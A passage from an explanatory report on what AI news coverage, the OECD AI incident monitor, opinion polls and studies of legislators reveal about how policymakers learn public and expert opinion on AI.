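The accuracy of the current method is also unclear, because the overview has no test results for the language models. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a test of the earlier software, which had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%. The test set contained 245 incidents and 94 other examples. Incidents are much rarer in real news, so a larger share of the events the software flags there could be false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 events were incidents, and the software found 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 9,900, then 99 of the 189 events it flagged would be false. In the test it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 other examples, though the developers had deliberately chosen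 difficult ones. The earlier software was worse at identifying the type of harm, with an F1 score of 0.57.

The OECD is relabelling its older incidents with the new method. Until it finishes, a change in the count around November 2024 could come from the software.

### What a rising count means

More incidents in the monitor could mean that AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or reporters are paying more attention to it. In *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation, the monitor's developers tried to account for media attention. They found that reported incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI-related news events.

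If 30 of 1,000 AI events are incidents one month and 60 of 2,000 are a year later, the share is 3% both times. The share would be the same whether people used AI twice as much and suffered twice as much harm, or newspapers assigned twice as many reporters to the subject while the amount of harm stayed the same. It can also fall when many product launches add harmless events to the total. Measuring the risk of using AI would require a different denominator, such as the number of people who used a chatbot or the distance that self-driving cars covered.

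Comparing kinds of harm by their share of coverage creates another difficulty. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline. If health accounted for 100 of 1,000 incidents in one year and 150 of 2,000 in the next, its share would drop from 10% to 7.5% even though the number of health incidents had risen by half.

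The OECD acknowledges most of these limits. It does not verify the articles, warns of errors and omissions, and says the incidents it records are probably only a subset of those that happen. It plans to add court rulings, decisions by regulators, and reports that people submit directly.

The OECD also publishes a tone score for AI news. It scores the first five sentences of each article with VADER, one of the word lists that the Rutgers researchers applied to headlines. A score above 0.1 counts as positive and one below −0.1 as negative. The average VADER score of the Rutgers headlines would count as positive under this rule.

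Officials who want to know what people think about AI have better sources than media sentiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on public opinion whose six main sources are all surveys, including Pew, LEAP and a yearly Ipsos poll in about 30 countries. It reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. A net tone score could not show both increases.

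### Where politicians look for public opinion

Politicians say they prefer news to polls as a guide to what the public wants. *How politicians learn about public opinion* (Walgrave and Soontjens, 2023) analysed how 775 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland ranked eight sources by usefulness in 2018. In the table, a score of 8 would mean that everyone ranked a source first, and 1 that everyone ranked it last.

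| Source of information about public opinion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with citizens | 6.34 |
| Traditional news media | 5.71 |
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 5.06 |
| Social movements and interest groups | 4.96 |
| Social media | 3.90 |
| Polls by other organisations | 3.76 |
| Polls by the politician's own party | 3.70 |
| Conversations with journalists | 2.56 |

Politicians in all five countries ranked contact with citizens as the most useful source of information about public opinion, and traditional media came second or third. Polls scored low, which is odd because a good poll needs much less correction than a casual conversation with a voter. Walgrave and Soontjens suggest that many issues have no poll to consult. Politicians may also like to present themselves as listening to voters rather than pollsters, and the ranking does not show what they actually read.

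Polls can matter a good deal when politicians see them. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) cites field experiments in which one poll of constituents, or a few dozen phone calls from them, changed how legislators voted.

Policymakers may rely on the news more to choose a subject than to decide what to do about it. *Mechanisms of political responsiveness* (Willems, Maes and Walgrave, 2024) reports a 2015 survey in which Belgian and Canadian politicians were asked to describe their most important political action of the past six months. Twelve percent said the initial idea came from the media, and 5% said it came from a scientist or other expert. When they named the sources that had helped them develop the idea, 18% mentioned the media and 27% scientists.

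Respondents could name one source for the first question and two for the second, which inflates the figures for the second. As a share of all sources named, the media fell from about 12% to 10%, while scientists rose from 5% to 15%. If AI policy follows the same pattern, a news story might persuade a politician to propose a law on deepfakes, and specialists might then have more influence on what the law says. But specialists would have less chance to point out a risk that the news ignored.

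### How well politicians estimate public opinion

Politicians are often wrong about what voters want. Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 American state legislators and candidates in 2014, roughly a fifth of those invited. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with certain policies, then compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
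|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

Every error made the public look more conservative than it was. Politicians of both parties made this mistake, Republicans more than Democrats. But politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, so their estimates ranked the districts fairly well but were poor measures of the level of support. A news index can have the same strength and weakness as a measure of public opinion.

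Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudged public opinion because of who contacted them, so the news does not seem to be the main cause. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to contact Republican politicians. The researchers add that the bias could shrink or reverse if the other side became more active. A state legislator who hears mostly from AI companies, or mostly from people who fear extinction, could similarly misjudge how worried the district is about AI.

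The errors are not peculiar to the United States. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. All but the Swiss estimated national or regional support for eight proposals, and the researchers polled citizens on the same proposals at about the same time. (The Swiss politicians estimated only the opinions of their own parties' voters.)

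The average estimate was wrong by 17.6 percentage points. Ordinary citizens doing the same task were wrong by 20.9 points, so years of professional experience seem to be worth about three points. To see how much either group knew, the researchers also worked out the error of a random guess. If the true share of supporters is s and someone picks any number from 0% to 100% with equal chance, the expected error is

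(s² + (1 − s)²) / 2.

A guess picked at random between 0% and 100% misses by an average of 25 points when support is 50% and 41 points when it is 90%. For the actual proposals, random guesses would have missed by an average of 29 to 32 points, depending on the country. Politicians clearly did better than that, but many of their errors were large enough to matter. They put the majority on the wrong side 29% of the time, and in 70% of those cases the majority was clear, with at least 60% of citizens on the same side.

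Politicians did no better with their own parties' voters. Pilet (2023) found that the errors in these four countries leaned conservative too.

It is hard to predict whether politicians estimate public opinion more or less accurately on AI than on other issues. Walgrave and colleagues chose prominent, non-technical proposals, and support for these should have been easier to estimate than support for, say, a licensing scheme for large models. But public concern about AI has been high in American polls since 2023, and a politician may only need to know that most people are uneasy.

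### What draws lawmakers' attention to AI

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that tested whether stories about AI attract as much interest from American state legislators as expert information does. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the country. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a false match by facial recognition software. Others offered facts about AI with a fact sheet. A control group received only basic information about the think tank.

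The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar about AI. Stories raised this engagement by 30% over the control message, and expert information raised it by about as much. The 30% is a relative increase, as a rise from 5% to 6.5% would be. Stories about AI's social harms worked as well as stories about economic competition with China, among both Democrats and Republicans.

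The random assignment makes this good evidence that a story can attract a lawmaker's attention, but not evidence of what the lawmaker then believes. A legislator who clicked on the story of a wrongful arrest might have concluded that such arrests are common, or might have attended the webinar and learned how often the software fails. Staff may also have opened many of the emails. The effect does not seem to be specific to AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five similar experiments on substance use, each with thousands of emails.

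Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were significantly more likely to respond, and those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded much more than others. A legislator with no staff may therefore depend more on whatever news reaches them, though Schiff and Schiff did not test this.

For a follow-up survey on AI policy, the same researchers and a colleague invited 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices, about 2% of those invited (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Even if those offices were a random sample, a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of almost nine points. Offices already interested in AI were also presumably more likely to reply.

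Jacobson and colleagues also studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early laws often won support from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to non-partisan experts and because advocates of the laws recruited academics whom both parties found credible. Informed opinion can thus reach lawmakers without appearing in a newspaper. But because advocates chose some of the experts, a legislator could hear from several and still get a poor idea of what most specialists think. Jacobson and colleagues add that lobbying has since become more coordinated and AI policy more partisan.

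Researchers have studied local officials less. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which found that local policymakers of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters.

For Congress, Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared three records of attention to AI from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million public posts on Twitter (now X), 5,773 New York Times articles and 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. One of the methods was vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past and the past of the others. In its simplest form, the equation for Congress is

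C(t) = a + b·C(t − 1) + c·P(t − 1) + d·N(t − 1) + error,

where C, P and N are the amounts of attention from Congress, the public and the news. If c is clearly above zero, a rise in public posts tends to come before a rise in posts from Congress, even after allowing for what Congress and the newspaper were already doing.

Schiff found that public attention predicted attention in Congress more strongly than news coverage did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that politicians follow the news. As with the Reddit posts that Fast and Horvitz studied, the public posts may have followed the news, and their writers were surely more interested in AI than the average voter. The news coverage also came from one newspaper, which cannot represent all the news that members of Congress see.

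The effect appeared for posts about AI in general and about its economic promise, but not for posts about ethics. About 19% of the public posts discussed innovation and 5% discussed ethics, compared with about 28% each for Congress's tweets. Members of Congress evidently got their interest in AI ethics elsewhere, perhaps from campaigners, hearings or their own staff. This was before ChatGPT, when members of Congress together posted about AI only once or twice a day.

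### Whether lawmakers misjudge the experts

These studies do not measure whether policymakers know what AI experts believe. Broockman and Skovron compared politicians' estimates of public opinion with citizens' actual views, as did Walgrave and colleagues. Schiff and Schiff counted clicks. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators about their own opinions, but a legislator can agree with most experts without knowing it, or know the experts' views and reject them.

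The claim that policymakers misread informed opinion on AI therefore rests on inference. Politicians value the news as a guide to opinion, and AI news quotes executives more than independent specialists. Politicians also misjudge their own voters, whom they meet far more often than they meet computer scientists, so they probably misjudge experts to some extent. But they hear from scientists directly too, especially once they begin drafting a law, and their errors about voters may come more from phone calls and town hall meetings than from newspapers.

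Researchers could test the charge with the method Walgrave and colleagues used for voter opinion. They could ask legislators what percentage of American AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, and compare the answers with the 56% in Pew's 2024 survey. A random guess would miss this by about 25 points on average. They could also ask for the median probability that AI researchers give to an extremely bad outcome, which was 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A random guess is a poor benchmark for this second question because it would miss by about 45 points on average, so a legislator who answered 20% would easily beat it despite giving four times the researchers' figure.

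The questions would have to specify which experts were surveyed, because AI safety leaders and conference authors give such different odds that a question about "experts" in general would have no single right answer. To test whether news coverage affects the legislators' answers, the researchers could show a randomly chosen half of them a summary of recent AI coverage before they answer.

The order of events rules out some explanations of what prompted the AI bills of autumn 2026. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and ten days before the first large poll on extinction began. Neither the resignation nor that poll can have prompted the announcement, though both may have helped the bill get attention afterwards.

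News outlets soon reported the poll alongside politicians' statements. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, included a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", but it does not establish that the poll influenced him. The headline describes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid, so a lawmaker who read only the headline would have overestimated how frightened voters said they were.

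Bill sponsors' speeches, press releases and choices of witnesses would be better evidence of how they read opinion on AI. Researchers could count how often these refer to news stories, polls and surveys of experts, and check which of those sources came out before the bill was first drafted. But politicians sometimes cite a poll to defend a decision they made for other reasons.

### What the news can tell policymakers that surveys cannot

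Policymakers have a good reason to use the news anyway, because reporters find harms that no survey asks about. Allaham and colleagues, whose study compared news coverage of AI risks in six countries, point to investigative reporting on the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system. They also mention COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A poll taken before these investigations could hardly have revealed either problem, because most people had never heard of the systems and those affected may not have known that software was involved.

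Allaham and colleagues also note that journalists are independent of AI companies, which have little incentive to publicise their own failures. News coverage is unrepresentative, but this matters much less when officials use it to find harms. One carefully documented case is enough to show that a system can harm people, and an official can then investigate how often it does. The OECD's monitor is similarly useful as a list of cases to investigate, despite the weaknesses of its total count.

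The news is less helpful with harms that build up slowly. Among Americans who told Pew that AI's risks are high, the most common reason was that it weakens human abilities and connections, yet this kind of harm got the least coverage in the six-country study. The monitor is likely to miss it too, since a gradual decline in students' writing is not a distinct event that a newspaper can report. The court rulings and regulators' decisions that the OECD plans to add would not help much, because they usually deal with distinct events too. Officials would learn more about such changes from repeated surveys or from studies that follow the same students and workers for several years.
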